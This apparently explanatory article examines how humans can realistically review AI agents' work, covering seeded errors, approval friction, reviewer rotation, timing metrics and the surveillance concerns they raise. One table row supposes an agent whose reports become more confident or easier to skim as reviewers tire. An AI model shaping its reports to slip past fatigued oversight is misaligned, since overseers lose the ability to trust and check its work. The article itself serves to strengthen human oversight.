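Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or disregard it when necessary. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such rules contain little about whether people can realistically do this at each decision.

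Mitchell and her co-authors list measures that might help. Their position paper does not test the measures, so the table shows some of them alongside the evidence for them.

| Measure | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Plant known errors in agents' work | Tested in letter searches; airport results are encouraging |
| Have reviewers record a verdict before seeing the tool's | Tested on mammograms, with mixed results |
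| Make reviewers take breaks | Often helps in long watching tasks; not tested on reviewers of agents |
| Rotate reviewers between tasks | Proposed for agents, drawing on research into other automation |
| Track review times and approval rates | Easy to measure, hard to interpret |
| Track whether reviewers ask for more information when more is at stake | New proposal |
| Track whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire | New proposal |

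Rotating reviewers between tasks may help them recover from tiredness and, if they sometimes do the work without AI, keep the skills needed to judge it. A programmer who still writes tax code, for example, is more likely to know what the deleted file was for. But a reviewer who has just moved may not know the new project well enough to recognise a harmful change. No trial has measured whether rotation does more good than harm for people who review AI agents' work.

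Friction means making people do mental work before they can approve. Mitchell and her co-authors suggest asking "what evidence would change your mind?" before an important approval. Experiments on rare targets give reason for caution about simpler kinds of friction. In harder searches, forced delays did not stop people from missing a larger share of targets when targets were rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that showing only half of a display at a time also failed, as did using an eye tracker to point out the areas people had not yet looked at. Filming people while they searched improved detection in general but did not narrow the gap between rare and common targets.

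One change of task did remove the effect. Researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled a target, rather than to say whether a target was present. People doing this task pick an item even when there is no target, so in a follow-up study other researchers then asked them to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. The effect returned. The first step could still be useful in reviewing agents. A reviewer could name the most worrying step in every trajectory, and a colleague who sees only those steps could decide whether each one is a problem. This arrangement is untested, and the colleague, too, would mostly see harmless cases.

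Reviewers' behaviour is easy to check because software already records how long they take and what they approve. Mitchell and her co-authors suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, or that take no longer when the agent's work is more complex. Neither pattern proves that a reviewer is missing more problems. Mammogram readers in England sped up considerably over a long session without a detectable fall in the cancers they found, and the rising approvals in the study of agents' code could reflect better code. Such signals would be better used to choose which reviewers to test with seeded problems, which measure detection directly.

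These checks are also a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge reviewers' general performance. Reviewers who know software times them can leave a trajectory open while they do something else. Mitchell and her co-authors suggest that a missed seeded error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They also recommend removing productivity targets that reward reviewers for approving as much as possible, because a reviewer who loses a bonus by stopping to investigate has a reason not to look closely.
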